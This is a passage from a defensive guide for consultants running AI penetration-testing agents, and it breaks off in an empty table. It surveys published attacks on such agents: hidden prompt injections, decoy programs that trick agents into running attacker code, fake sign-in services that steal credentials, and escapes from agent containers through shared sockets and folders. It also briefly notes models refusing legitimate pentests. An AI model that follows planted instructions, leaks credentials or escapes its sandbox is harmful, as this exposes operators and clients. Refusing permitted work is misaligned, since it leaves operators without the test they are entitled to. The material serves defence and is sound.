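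Friendly Fire strongly supports part of AI Now's advice. A classifier is not a security boundary, and an agent that relies on one should not run a stranger's code on a laptop full of credentials. The case against separated designs is much weaker, because the researchers didn't test one. They point to past flaws in Claude Code's sandbox, which are a good reason to use more than one layer of isolation. But separation still makes an attack harder, because a convincing README is no longer enough and the attacker needs a second, unrelated flaw to reach the host.

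Anthropic and OpenAI have said little publicly about the attack. Milanov and Khlaaf reported it to both companies, whose disclosure policies don't cover it, and neither Infosecurity Magazine nor The Hacker News quotes a reply. The sandbox check in Anthropic's reference harness suggests the company thinks defences shouldn't depend on hardening the model alone, and Kurakin and colleagues conclude the same.

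### Review in two passes

The consultant can separate the powers by reading the code first and running it later, in a different place. The first pass is a read-only review with the restricted options from the previous step. Besides looking for vulnerabilities, the agent should list every command the documentation recommends, every download the build or tests would make, and anything in the repository that seems out of place.

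The consultant should also look for compiled programs without the agent's help, since the models in Friendly Fire misjudged one. On Linux or macOS, this command lists files in the usual formats for Linux, macOS and Windows programs:

```sh
find review -type f -exec file {} + | grep -E 'ELF|Mach-O|PE32'
```

A Python library rarely needs to ship such files, so the consultant should ask the client or the maintainers about any that turn up. The command doesn't find scripts, which can be just as harmful. Comparing the repository with the package that the publisher distributes, as Sonnet 5 did in some runs, can reveal added files of any kind, unless the attacker has altered both.

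A break after the read-only pass lets the consultant act on warnings before anything has run. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 each recorded a mismatch and then ran the program moments later, with nobody there to read the warning.

In the second pass, the consultant chooses which findings need a running copy of the library and writes down the commands for building and testing it. The agent then works in an isolated worker with no client files, credentials or network access. If the build needs to download dependencies, the consultant should fetch them beforehand on a separate disposable machine. The agent may still be tricked into running a hostile program, but that program would find no client files or credentials to steal and would have no network connection for sending data out.

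## Testing a live target that may be a trap

Suppose the client now asks the consultant to test the finished product too, running on the client's own server. The consultant has to treat even a friendly client's server as possibly hostile, because other people can put things on it. Customers post comments and upload files, a supplier may manage part of the server, and an intruder may already be inside.

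Since 2024, researchers have worked out what a server can do to an agent that probes it. Early methods inserted commands into the server's replies, but the newest methods don't use commands.

### Mantis

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents Mantis, a free program meant to protect servers from criminals' AI agents. Mantis runs fake services beside the real ones and makes them look easy to break into. When an agent breaks into one, Mantis adds a prompt injection to the reply. It hides the text so that a person looking at a terminal or browser sees nothing unusual, while the agent receives all of it.

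Mantis waits for the break-in partly because its developers treat a break-in as evidence of bad intent. They also found that an agent was easier to steer after it had made some progress. Text that presented the next command as the last step of the attack worked better than text that told the agent to ignore its instructions.

A defender could use Mantis in two ways. The aggressive way was to get the agent to run a command that gave the defender control of the agent's machine. The milder way was to send the agent into an endless tree of fake folders, where the agent's owner paid for every listing it read. In tests, no agent left the tree, even when one listing contained thousands of folders.

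The researchers tested three agents, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on three very easy practice machines, and ran each combination ten times. Mantis achieved its aim in about 95% of runs, and the agents completed their attack in under 3%. Without Mantis, the best agent succeeded in more than 90% of runs. The easy machines were a fair test because each had a real weakness that could have drawn the agent away from the decoy.

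Those models are long out of date, and explicit injections of this kind now mostly fail. Mantis's method of detecting attackers is still a problem for honest testers, though. An authorised pentest agent is supposed to break into weak services, so Mantis would respond to the consultant's agent just as it does to a criminal's.

### Injected server responses

In August 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tried a similar attack on CAI, an open-source AI pentest tool (*Cybersecurity AI*, 2025). Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI. Rynning, who works for Oracle, had found and reported the weakness. A developer has little reason to exaggerate a flaw in its own product, so the attack results are fairly credible, but the results for the company's fix need more caution.

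The researchers had CAI examine a web page on a server they controlled. The page contained a fake system notice about a vulnerability, with a disguised command for the agent to run. In the published example, CAI took under 20 seconds to report finding a vulnerability, decode the command and prepare to run it. The researchers then stopped it. Another page got CAI to send its environment variables, including an API key, to the server, so an attacker would have gained the key without taking control of anything.

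Across 14 variants with ten attempts each, 128 of the 140 attempts (91%) worked. The success rate ranged from 100% for direct commands to 70% for instructions hidden in comments. The paper also gives a success rate of "100%", which means only that each variant worked at least once.

CAI already had some guardrails, and every variant initially got past them. The developers then added a stronger defence with four parts:

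- containers in which CAI can run its commands
- a check on web responses before the model reads them, with a label marking them as data
- a block on saving scripts that contain certain disguised commands
- filters on what enters and leaves the agent, some of which use a language model

With this defence on, none of the 140 attempts worked. It added an average of about 12 milliseconds, much less than a typical language model call takes, so simple text patterns probably did most of the blocking. Such patterns are good at catching attacks that the people writing them have already seen. The researchers wrote both the attacks and the defence, and they report no test against new attacks. They also don't name the model, so readers can't tell how much of the 91% was due to a weak model.

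Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning themselves call the defence fragile, because any new ability in a model may create a way to bypass it. Ten months later, Pasquini and colleagues tested CAI with its optional guardrails on and still ran their own code on CAI's worker, using a decoy with no injected instructions.

### A decoy that gives no instructions

Pasquini and colleagues call their method "agent-phishing" because it resembles an email that persuades someone to open an attachment. One of their decoys looked like a developer's web server with a folder left open by mistake. The folder contained encrypted password files and a small, documented program that was the only way to decrypt them. The decoy contained no instructions addressed to the agent. But passwords are useful to an agent trying to break in, and to read these it had to download the program and run it on its own worker.

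Current models inspect an unfamiliar program before running it. This program passed inspection because it contained no malicious code and did what its documentation described. But it had a programming mistake that honest developers often make, and a data file on the server was built to exploit it. When the agent opened the file, the attacker's command ran unseen. The program then printed the correct password, so the agent had no reason to suspect anything.

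The other two decoys used the same idea with a tool for restoring databases and a tool for unpacking configuration files. The researchers combined the three decoys with six models and ten AI pentest tools, and ran each combination once, for a total of 180 runs. Each run went like this:

1. The test system started two new containers, one for the decoy server and one for the agent.
2. The agent received an instruction to carry out a full penetration test of the server.
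3. The run ended when the planted command ran, the agent declared the job finished, or the agent reached 70 turns.
4. The planted command created a marker file, so nobody had to judge whether the attack had worked.

The command ran in 176 of the 180 runs, or 97.8%. Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 each ran it in all 30 of their runs, GPT-5.5 in 29 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 27. In the other four runs, the model refused to begin a penetration test. Whenever a model agreed to begin, it found the program, downloaded it, inspected it and ran it. The refusals hardly count as a defence, because they leave the operator without a test.

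The agents had been told they were working in an untrusted environment. The warning evidently made no difference, much like the written security rules that Zhu and colleagues gave Codex.

The researchers also built a system that automatically generates new decoys and the flawed programs to go with them, so a list of known decoys would quickly go out of date.

### How much weight the 180 runs can bear

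If the 180 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be roughly 94% to 99%. That range is too narrow because every run used one of three decoys, and all three relied on the same trick. A different trick might succeed much less often, and the experiment can't show how much less.

To run so many tests, Pasquini and colleagues copied each of the ten tools' standing instructions and main tool definitions into a common framework based on the coding agent OpenCode, instead of running the original tools. They left out Artemis and another tool, nebula, because they couldn't reproduce them faithfully. The experiment therefore mainly tests six models under ten sets of instructions. The copies may lack features of the original harnesses that might have helped, such as a separate checking agent. However, the researchers also checked their attacks by hand from start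 to finish, and they used the actual tools when they demonstrated escapes to the host.

The researchers also designed the decoys themselves and chose this approach because they had found it especially reliable. They don't report how many other designs failed. They work for Cracken, which sells an AI security-testing product that competes with the free tools in the study and was not tested, so they have a reason to make those tools look bad. However, they published enough detail for others to check the results.

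The main difference between the decoy servers and a real website is that each decoy server seems to have offered little besides the decoy, so an agent with 70 turns was almost certain to reach it. On the client's server, the agent might find a real vulnerability or run out of time before reaching a decoy. The Mantis tests were more realistic in this respect. The 97.8% is therefore better evidence of how an agent responds to a good decoy than of how often a hostile website would hijack a test.

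None of the tools asked a person for approval, so the experiment also doesn't show whether an operator would have prevented the attack. The researchers didn't give the same decoys to human testers either. An experienced tester might well have run the program too, since it looked clean.

These are good reasons to distrust the exact figure, but they do little to weaken the practical conclusion, because six models from six developers all failed in the same way. Friendly Fire, which came a month later from an institute with no competing product, used a similar deception in a repository. Even if the rate on real websites were a tenth of 97.8%, a consultant who often tests hostile systems would see a failure before long.

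### A false sign-in service

An attacker may want the agent's passwords more than its worker. Many websites use an identity provider, a separate service that checks the user's password and tells the site the result. To test what a logged-in user can do, an agent needs a test account and has to follow the site's redirect to the identity provider, which is often at a different address.

*Oh Hai AI! Pwning AI Pentesters* (Vervier, 2026), a talk at the TROOPERS security conference, showed how an attacker could steal a pentesting agent's credentials. The attacker sets up a fake identity provider and mentions it where the agent is likely to look, such as in a support ticket, a bug report or a user's profile. The agent finds the reference while exploring and tries to log in. The fake service records the password, any one-time code and any access token, then returns a believable error so that the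 agent tries again.

This attacker needs much less access than one who runs a decoy server. Any customer who can post a comment on the client's product could plant the reference. A sandbox doesn't help much, because the agent itself sends the password over a connection it needs for the test.

Vervier argues that the flaw is in the design and that the usual fixes fail. A list of approved identity providers excludes the private ones that many companies run. Checking that the site sent the agent to the sign-in page doesn't work for undocumented services. Better instructions don't help a model verify who owns an address, and asking a person defeats the purpose of an autonomous tool.

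These objections are strong for a company that sells one product to thousands of customers, but much weaker for a consultant with one client. The client knows which identity provider it uses, so the consultant can ask for the provider's address and block the agent from logging in anywhere else. Asking a person about each new sign-in address would probably be necessary only once or twice in a test.

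The slides don't give success rates or name the products the attack worked on, so it is unclear how often it succeeds against current agents. But the attack only requires the agent to use the credentials it was given for logging in. Vervier advises operators to use accounts created only for the test, change their passwords as soon as it ends, and search comments and other user content for planted references.

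The talk also explains that a server can recognise an agent by hiding a short encoded message in a page and timing the response, because a model decodes the message almost at once and a person takes much longer. The attacker can then try to make the agent attack other companies or treat services on its own machine as part of the target.

### Decoys as a defence

Honest website owners can use the same deceptions. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes 15 techniques for misleading, detecting or stopping AI attackers, and comes with a free tool, CHeaT, that plants them on a server. Eleven of the 15 depend on false information. For instance, an agent stopped looking for known vulnerabilities after reading a false log entry that they had all been fixed. When files referred to one another in a circle, GPT-4o identified the loop but followed it again to "double check".

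False leads can also keep the tool from following real ones. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave PentestGPT one obviously valuable task and kept adding irrelevant ones to its list. After about 60 additions, it picked the valuable task around 20% of the time, down from 100%. This matters even if nobody wants to attack the consultant's laptop. A supplier that wants a clean report could fill its part of the server with false leads and reassuring notices, and the client would then not learn about some of the product's vulnerabilities.

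Rewriting the techniques as explicit prompt injections helped in a few cases but generally made them less effective, because the models or their safeguards noticed the manipulation. So by 2025 there was already some evidence that plain lies worked better on agents than commands did.

CHeaT's best-known result is a 100% success rate in defending 11 practice machines. PentestGPT, running GPT-4o, attacked each machine three times with the defence and three times without it. It never got into a defended machine. But it also failed to get into four of the 11 without the defence, so only the other seven are evidence that CHeaT works.

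Warning the agent about traps also made it reject most harmless material. Without a warning, the planted material worked on GPT-4o 84% of the time. When the instructions described the traps and told the agent to avoid them, that rate fell to about 1%, but the agent also rejected 94% of harmless material. Combining several detectors gave a better balance, with 14% of traps still working and 25% of harmless material rejected. A consultant who warns an agent about traps may therefore find that it tests almost nothing, although newer models can probably distinguish traps from harmless material more often than GPT-4o could.

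Ayzenshteyn and colleagues assumed that skilled human testers would avoid some of their cruder lures, including a link labeled as a trap in its address. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, reports on a larger study in which Prinos, Brush and Denton compared 10,962 decisions by 21 AI models with those of 47 human security testers. They concluded that deception still works on AI attackers, but for "entirely different reasons" than on people. If so, a consultant's sense of what looks suspicious doesn't reliably predict what will fool the agent.

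BlackSea, the free trap-setting program, uses the same methods as agent-phishing, but its creators' paper doesn't measure how well it protects a server. The 180 runs suggest that BlackSea's decoys could catch current agents, but they don't show how often the program would stop a real attack before the agent found another way in.

### The legal limits of hitting back

Some defensive decoys stay on the owner's server and only delay or detect an agent. Others hack back by getting the agent to run code that gives the defender access to the operator's machine. In 2024, Pasquini and colleagues acknowledged that hacking back raises legal and ethical concerns that limit where defenders can use it, and they ran their own tests only on isolated systems. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* discusses the risk that others will misuse its techniques, but its ethics section doesn't address the law on hacking back.

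Many countries make it a crime to access someone else's computer without permission, and being attacked first does not obviously excuse it. A practical objection is that the machine hosting the agent may belong to an authorised tester, or to an innocent company whose systems a criminal has taken over. A website owner considering a decoy of this kind should get legal advice in the countries involved. Decoys that only record or delay an agent carry less legal risk because they don't require access to anyone else's machine.

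The law gives the consultant little protection during a test. It won't deter a criminal who has taken over part of the client's server. An honest defender may not realise the test is authorised, especially if the client forgot to tell the hosting company that owns the server.

### Before starting the test

The consultant should get the following from the client in writing:

- permission for the test, including from any hosting company or supplier whose systems it will reach
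- the exact addresses that the agent may contact
- the address of the identity provider and the test accounts to use there
- the name and telephone number of somebody who can answer questions while the test is running
- a list of any decoys on the system

The client may want to keep its decoys secret to find out whether they work. In that case, the contact person should at least know where they are, so the consultant can call and ask about a suspected decoy.

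Running the test in stages is safer than letting the tool run from start to finish. First, the agent maps the site without any passwords. The consultant then reviews the findings and removes anything that looks planted before the agent logs in. Few autonomous tools can pause for approval at a chosen point, so splitting the run into stages provides that pause. Limiting time and spending for each stage keeps an endless maze from becoming expensive.

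### Signs of a decoy

| What the operator sees | Why it is suspicious | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valuable files that only a program from the same server can open | All three decoys in the 180-run experiment used this arrangement | Keep the agent from running the program |
| A sign-in page at an address the client did not list | It may be collecting passwords | Block it and ask the client |
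| A famous old vulnerability on a server that is otherwise up to date | Agents are drawn to well-known flaws, so decoys imitate them | Have a person check it before the agent exploits it |
| Text in the raw log that does not appear on the screen | Mantis hides its instructions this way | Pause the test and read the raw log |
| Endless folders, circular references or rising costs without new findings | The agent may be in a maze | End the session and exclude that part of the site |
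| A notice that the system is fully patched | It may be there to make the agent give up | Test anyway |

None of these signs proves that something is a decoy. Real servers often have forgotten passwords and old software, and a good decoy closely resembles a real server. A careful attacker can also avoid most of the signs in the table. The consultant should therefore watch what the agent is about to do at least as closely as what the server looks like.

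### When to hand over to a person

Three actions should always wait for a person's decision, however ordinary the server looks:

- running a program or script that came from the target
- sending a password, key or token to an address for the first time
- contacting anything outside the agreed list, including services on the agent's own machine

The items on this list come up much less often than ordinary commands, so the consultant can consider each one carefully. Instructions to the model are not enough to enforce the list. Some tools can enforce part of it in code, as ptai does with addresses outside the agreed scope. Where the tool has no such control, the consultant has to impose limits from outside it.

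Before approving an agent's request to run a program from the target, the consultant should consider whether the test needs it. Inspecting the program is not enough, because the models in the 180-run experiment inspected theirs and still missed the flaw, and a person would probably have missed it too. Encrypted password files in a public folder, for example, are already a finding, and the client can say whether they are genuine without anyone decrypting them. If the program has to run, it should run on a separate disposable machine with no passwords and no network connection.

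### When to stop the test

The consultant should stop the test if a program from the target has already run without approval, if a password has gone to an unknown address, or if the agent has contacted a system outside the agreed scope. The next steps are:

1. Disconnect the worker from the network, but don't delete it yet.
2. Save the logs from outside the worker, where an intruder is less able to alter them.
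3. Call the client's contact and describe what happened.
4. Change every password, key and token that the agent could read.
5. Start any later session on a new worker with an empty memory, because false information from the target may remain in the old one.

The consultant should assume that an attacker controls the worker and may be trying to reach the host, until evidence shows otherwise. Asking the agent whether anything went wrong is no use. In the 180-run experiment, the planted program gave the correct answer and exited normally, so the agent would have had nothing to report.

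The client's contact can say whether the client placed the decoy. If so, the test can continue around it, and the report should mention that the decoy worked. If not, someone else put it on the client's server, and the client needs to investigate at once instead of waiting for the final report.

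## Isolating the part that runs commands

Once a hostile target has tricked the agent, the attacker controls the worker, and the damage depends on what separates the worker from the laptop. *Red Teaming the AI Red-team*, a talk by Pasquini and Bazyli based on an earlier stage of the twelve-tool study, tells operators to "Assume your worker will be compromised". Operators who follow this rule need isolation that holds whether a good decoy works 98% of the time or 5%.

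### The audit of twelve tools

In June 2026 Pasquini and colleagues reported how far an attacker could get from the worker in each of twelve open-source AI pentest tools. They used the default configurations, except that they turned on any optional sandbox or guardrails. They also assumed that the operator had replaced any default passwords and reset the worker's container after every job, although few of the tools require or recommend a reset. An operator who skips these precautions is more exposed than the results suggest.

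| What the attacker could do | Tools | Exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run code on the worker | 12 of 12 | None |
| Use the worker against any target, despite guardrails | 12 of 12 | None |
| Steal secrets, such as model keys | 11 of 12 | Strix |
| Reach the host in some form | 10 of 12 | Strix, Artemis |
| Run code on the host | 8 or 9 of 12 | Strix, Artemis, RedAmon and possibly PentestGPT |

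The last row has two figures because the paper reports eight tools in its text but marks nine in its table of results. The difference is probably PentestGPT. The table marks it as allowing code execution on the host, but it is missing from a separate list of how each escape worked, so eight is the safer number to quote.

Three of the ten tools in the fourth row (METATRON, nebula and xalgorix) have no sandbox, so no escape was needed. Nine other tools use containers, and in seven of those the researchers got from the container to the host, at least partly. In RedAmon, they reached the host's network and the services on it but did not run code as an ordinary host program.

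The paper explains six of those seven escapes, and none of the six needed a flaw in Linux or Docker. Each used a folder, service or privilege that the tool's developers had made available to the container. A stronger kind of sandbox with the same openings wouldn't have helped much.

Seven of the twelve tools have guardrails meant to block dangerous commands or forbidden addresses. RedAmon, for example, has a list of about 150 sensitive domains, including government and bank websites. But these guardrails check only the requests the model sends to the worker. An attacker who controls the worker can bypass them by running commands on it directly. The tool's normal display would show nothing unusual, and the operator would have to read the worker's raw logs to find these commands.

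The researchers' employer sells a competing product, but the audit is easier to check than their 180-run deception experiment because anyone can read an open-source tool's container settings.

Pasquini and colleagues identify the exact version of each tool they tested, but they don't report warning the developers or seeing any fixes. The clearest public record since then concerns PentAGI. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14784* (2026), published on 6 July, lists a sandbox flaw in the part of PentAGI that controls Docker. At that time, the developers had not yet accepted a proposed fix. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18593* (2026) lists another sandbox flaw, made public on 3 August, and records that the developers did not respond to the report. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-18593* (2026) still listed no fixed version on 1 November.

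Neither flaw clearly matches one in the audit. Until an operator has read a tool's current settings, it is safest to assume that the audit's findings still apply.

### Why the workers could reach the host

The simplest cause is the lack of a sandbox. METATRON, nebula and xalgorix run the worker as an ordinary program on the operator's laptop. The operator can fix this without changing the tool's code by running the whole tool in a virtual machine.

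Shared folders are a less obvious cause. The worker has to hand over reports and other files, and the easiest way is through a folder that it can write to and the orchestrator can read. This becomes dangerous when the orchestrator also loads code or settings from that folder.

PentestGPT made this mistake. It keeps its logins and Claude Code's settings in the same Docker volume, and the account that runs the agent's commands can write to that volume. The settings can contain hooks, so an attacker who controls that account can add one and control Claude Code the next time it starts. PentestAgent shares a settings folder from the host. That folder can list MCP servers, which PentestAgent then starts on the host.

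Developers usually have an innocent reason for sharing a folder. In RedAmon, several containers share the tool's source code with the host. According to RedAmon's documentation, this lets developers' edits take effect after a restart, without a rebuild. Any edits an attacker makes to the shared code would also take effect after a restart.

Some tools also have internal services that accept requests from anyone who can reach them. AIRecon, one of the less popular tools in the audit, runs its orchestrator on the host and doesn't require a login. The worker shares the host's network, so an attacker on the worker can send requests to the orchestrator. One of the orchestrator's tools runs Python code on the host instead of in the container, and the model will run that tool because the attacker's request looks like a message from the operator.

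AIRecon's developers advertise a local model, a Docker sandbox and "completely offline" operation with no API keys. This setup keeps the client's data away from a model provider but doesn't close the route from the worker to the host.

Giving the worker control of Docker is worse. Programs use the Docker socket to send commands to Docker's background service, which normally runs with administrator rights on the host. Any program that can use the socket can start a container with access to all of the host's files. Tools often use the socket to start extra containers during a job. DarkMoon and PentAGI both share it, and PentAGI's example settings turn this on, so operators who follow the quick-start instructions share the socket without choosing to.

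AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) describes a program for confining coding agents that shared the Docker socket with the agent by default. The program also hid the home folder and blocked selected paths, but neither measure helped because Docker ran the agent's commands outside the sandbox. In July 2026 the developer changed the default, so users now have to request Docker access.

The remaining cause is that developers grant privileges for port scanning. Scanners such as nmap need a Linux privilege called NET_RAW to send specially built packets. Docker grants NET_RAW by default, so many scans need little or nothing beyond its normal settings. Pasquini and colleagues, however, treat NET_RAW as an extra that developers have to add.

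Several tools have much more access than that. CAI and PentestAgent run a container in privileged mode, and the researchers found four separate ways to escape CAI's. AIRecon, CAI and DarkMoon use the host's network directly. Strix also has low-level network privileges, but the researchers found no reliable escape from it, so those privileges alone are probably not enough for one. They still expose more of the kernel to attack, and Pasquini and colleagues rightly count each one as a loss of isolation.

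### A design that expects the worker to fail

Pasquini and colleagues propose a design in which the worker is disposable and the orchestrator treats it as hostile. The two run in separate containers on separate networks. The worker holds no keys, no memory of earlier jobs and no files the operator would mind losing. The orchestrator could run directly on the host, but the researchers put it in its own container in case another barrier fails.

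The worker and the orchestrator share no folders. One channel carries commands to the worker and returns their output. Another copies finished files to an isolated folder on the orchestrator's side, where a person or a program can inspect them before anyone opens them. The operator connects to the orchestrator through a login that the worker doesn't have.

The orchestrator also runs as few tools as possible. AIRecon's Python tool is one example of the risk, but even a tool that only saves a report could write to one of the orchestrator's own startup files if it accepts any file name the model gives it.

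Scanners that need special privileges run in containers of their own. The model can't run commands there, and can only fill in a few permitted settings. A port scan of the client's server would go like this:

1. The model requests a scan and gives an address and a range of ports.
2. The orchestrator checks that the request contains nothing else and passes it to the scanner's container.
3. The scanner sends its packets through an egress control, which blocks any address outside the agreed scope.
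4. The orchestrator receives the results, treats them as untrusted text and adds them to the prompt.
5. The model chooses a follow-up test that needs no special privileges, and the orchestrator sends that command to the ordinary worker.
6. If the test produces a file for the report, the orchestrator copies it to the isolated folder.

An attacker who takes over the ordinary worker at step 5 gains no scanning privileges, keys or control of Docker.

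Isolation fails if the channels to and from the isolated part allow more than intended. RedAmon already had a privileged scanner behind an interface, but a caller could change the settings that decided which program the interface started. Strix, which did best in the audit, marks the end of a command's output with text tags, which a compromised worker can imitate to make its output look like a message from the operator. PentesterLab (2026) recounts that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a proxy for software packages.

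The design takes a lot of work because someone has to build and maintain several containers and write an interface for each privileged tool. Each restriction also removes features. For instance, the nmap interface has to leave out nmap's scripting option because a script could run any code in the privileged container. Testers often use those scripts, so they would have to run them on the ordinary worker, where some may not work.

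Pasquini and colleagues say that only a few functions need special privileges and that developers know in advance which ones. This is plausible for port scanning, but less so for writing exploits. RAPTOR's container needs privileged mode for a debugger, and someone investigating a crash can't easily list every debugger command beforehand.

Even if the design works, an attacker on the worker can misuse whatever network access the test requires, and false information saved in the agent's memory can affect later jobs. The researchers suggest sharing as little memory as possible between jobs because they know of no reliable automatic check for false information.

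The researchers don't report building or testing the whole design, so their claim that it "yields security guarantees" rests on argument. The argument is fairly strong, because each part of the design closes an attack route they had used themselves. Strix adds a little support, since it was the only tool from which they could not steal secrets, but it is a single case and they don't explain which of its features prevented the theft.

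### Applying the design to a finished tool

A consultant on a fixed fee won't rebuild PentestGPT. The usual alternative is to put the entire tool inside a container or a virtual machine. In every arrangement that Anthropic's guide to isolation compares, Claude Code itself runs inside the boundary.

This protects the laptop but leaves the orchestrator and the worker together, so an attacker who takes over the worker also gets the tool's settings and any key stored with it. *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) compares 14 sandbox products for coding agents and makes the same point, that isolation "doesn't protect the sandbox from itself."

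This is often an acceptable compromise for a short job if the virtual machine is disposable and contains only one client's material. An attacker could then steal that job's files and perhaps a model key, but not the records of earlier clients.

The library audit also allows a simple form of separation, because by the second pass the consultant has a short list of findings and the commands needed to test them. The consultant can run those commands personally in an isolated container and copy the output into the read-only session. The agent then has no worker, and the consultant serves as the narrow channel between the agent and the container. This is too slow for fuzzing or a long web test but practical for five or six findings. The output is still untrusted text, and a hostile library could use it to mislead the agent about the results.

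Good isolation also reduces the need for approval prompts. Anthropic says that a tight boundary lets operators relax their supervision, and that it built its ready-made container for Claude Code so the agent could run unattended. This applies only to actions whose harm would stay inside the boundary. The client's live server is outside it, so a person still needs to supervise actions that could damage the server.

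### Five ways to isolate the worker

**Operating-system sandboxes.** Anthropic's sandbox runtime needs no container image and hardly slows programs down. But it blocks network connections that don't go through its proxy, so most port scans won't work. Like a container, it shares the host's kernel.

Pasquini and Bazyli's advice to "never let the LLM decide when to enforce a policy" applies to the sandbox. Some coding agents let the model ask to run a command outside the sandbox, and in Codex a classifier may grant the request. The consultant should turn off these exceptions during an audit.

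Researchers have also disclosed flaws in coding agents' own sandboxes, including CVE-2026-39861, CVE-2026-25725 and one involving Git worktrees. Cymulate's *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind* describes a class of escape that recurs across several agents. A built-in sandbox is still useful as an inner layer, but these flaws mean a consultant shouldn't rely on it alone when running untrusted code.

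**Containers.** Trail of Bits' *Claude Code in a devcontainer* is a ready-made container from a security company, meant for auditors who want to review client code without approval prompts. For building and testing the library by hand, a stricter container might look like this:

```sh
docker run --rm -it --name worker --runtime=runsc \
  --network none --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
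  --read-only --user 1000:1000 \
  --memory 4g --pids-limit 512 \
  --tmpfs /tmp --tmpfs /work:rw,exec,size=2g \
  --env HOME=/work --workdir /work \
  -v "$PWD/review:/src:ro" audit-image bash
```

The container has no network, no special privileges and only a read-only copy of the library. It can write only to temporary storage, which disappears when the container stops. The `exec` option lets compiled tests run in `/work`, since Docker otherwise forbids running programs from temporary storage. The image must already contain the compiler and the library's dependencies.

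Like Anthropic's suggested settings, this example uses an ordinary account inside the container. Pasquini and colleagues consider the worker's administrator rights inside its container mostly irrelevant unless another setting is also unsafe. Because unsafe settings were so common in their audit, an ordinary account is still worth using wherever the tools will run under one.

**gVisor.** The `--runtime=runsc` option in the example turns on gVisor, a free program that adds another layer of isolation to a container. A normal container sends its system calls straight to the host's kernel. gVisor handles most of them in a separate program called Sentry, and Linux's own restrictions confine Sentry. According to gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*, an attacker usually needs to chain several exploits to get through both layers.

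The extra work makes some programs much slower. Anthropic reports that pure computation runs at almost full speed, simple system calls run at about half speed, and programs that constantly open and close files run 10 to 200 times slower. A large build or a fuzzer that reads thousands of small files could run much more slowly. Because gVisor imitates Linux, a program that depends on an unusual Linux feature may also fail or behave differently.

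gVisor's developers do not treat an escape through an exposed Docker socket as a flaw in gVisor, and they regard access to a folder that the operator has shared as intended behavior. They also warn that using the host's network directly exposes more of the host's kernel. So gVisor would not have rescued the tools in the audit that had those openings.

gVisor is the sandbox that Anthropic's *Defending Code Reference Harness* requires, unless the operator overrides the check, before it executes a target's code. A setup script installs gVisor and tests the isolation, and each agent's container can connect only to the Claude API. Anthropic exempts the skills that just read and write files, which is sensible, because a stranger's code can't attack the kernel until something runs it. The check also means that an operator in a hurry has to choose to remove the protection, whereas PentAGI's operators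 have to choose to add it.

**Virtual machines.** Anthropic rates both well-configured virtual machines and gVisor "excellent", and cautions that a virtual machine isn't automatically safer. Its safety depends largely on how many devices, such as screens and network cards, the hypervisor emulates, because each adds code that might contain a flaw.

Firecracker, a minimal kind of virtual machine, leaves out most of those devices. It starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory. In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), an agent using GPT-5.6-Cyber was instructed to break out. It escaped from an ordinary virtual machine but not from Firecracker. Most hostile targets will be a less severe test than this, but an attacker who controls a worker can use a capable model too. The consultant should keep the host's software up to date, remove features the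 job doesn't need and avoid leaving a worker running for days.

Docker Sandboxes are an easier way to get a minimal virtual machine on a laptop. OSTechNix reports that they prevent the agent from accessing the laptop's own Docker service but let it read and write the project folder by default. Since version 0.42.0, the operator can create a sandbox with no shared folder, according to Docker's *Architecture*. This is the better choice for hostile code. Docker's *Release notes* (2026) include a late-2026 fix for a bug that could have let links in a shared folder make Docker overwrite other files on the host.

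**A separate computer.** A spare laptop shares no kernel or virtual-machine software with the consultant's main computer, so an attacker who takes over the laptop can reach the main computer only over a network or through a file someone copies back. The laptop should have no saved logins and be on its own network, such as a guest network that can't reach the office's other machines. The consultant has to buy it, keep it updated and wipe it between clients.

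A rented server can do the same job if the cloud account holds nothing else and the client agrees to have its material there. Some tools can run just the worker on a separate machine. According to BestHub's *PentAGI*, PentAGI supports dedicated worker machines, which would separate the worker from both the orchestrator and the laptop.

| Method | Strength | Overhead | What breaks | What can still get through |
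| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating-system sandbox | Good with default settings | Very low | Port scans and other direct connections | Kernel flaws; exceptions that the model requests |
| Container | Depends on the settings | Low | Tools that need privileges the operator has removed | Kernel flaws; shared folders, sockets and networks |
| gVisor | Excellent if set up correctly | From almost none to 200 times slower | Programs that need unusual Linux features; builds with many small files | The same shared folders, sockets and networks |
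| Virtual machine | Excellent if set up correctly | High for a full machine, low for Firecracker | Easy file sharing; some hardware access | Flaws in the virtual-machine software; shared folders |
| Separate computer | Strongest | Cost of the machine and time to wipe it | Convenience | The network; files that someone brings back |

These methods can be combined. RAPTOR's privileged container is a poor boundary on the consultant's laptop, but if it runs inside a virtual machine, an attacker who escapes the container reaches only the virtual machine. Using a virtual machine also makes a tool that requires the Docker socket tolerable, because the socket then controls a separate copy of Docker that runs only that tool's containers.

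### Check the settings in force

Once the worker has started, the consultant can ask Docker which settings it actually received, including any that a launch script added:

```sh
docker inspect --format '{{.HostConfig.Privileged}}
{{.HostConfig.NetworkMode}} {{.HostConfig.CapAdd}}
{{.HostConfig.Runtime}} {{json .Mounts}}' worker
```

For the container above, the output should be `false`, `none`, an empty list, `runsc`, and one shared folder marked as not writable. `true` on the first line means privileged mode, and `host` on the second means the worker uses the laptop's network. Any mention of `docker.sock` is a reason to stop. Some tools start several containers, so the consultant should list them with `docker ps` during the trial run and inspect each one.

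This check covers the container's settings but not the services it can reach. If the worker has network access, the consultant should also try to open the tool's control page from inside the worker. If the page opens without a login, an attacker on the worker could use it too.

### Choosing by target and task

Once the consultant builds the library, it needs strong isolation but no network. Testing the client's website requires a network connection, but isolation can be weaker because the test involves less of the target's code. For either job, a more cautious choice than the one in the table is usually only somewhat slower or less convenient.

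| Target and task | Isolation to start with | Settings that matter most |
| --- | --- | --- |
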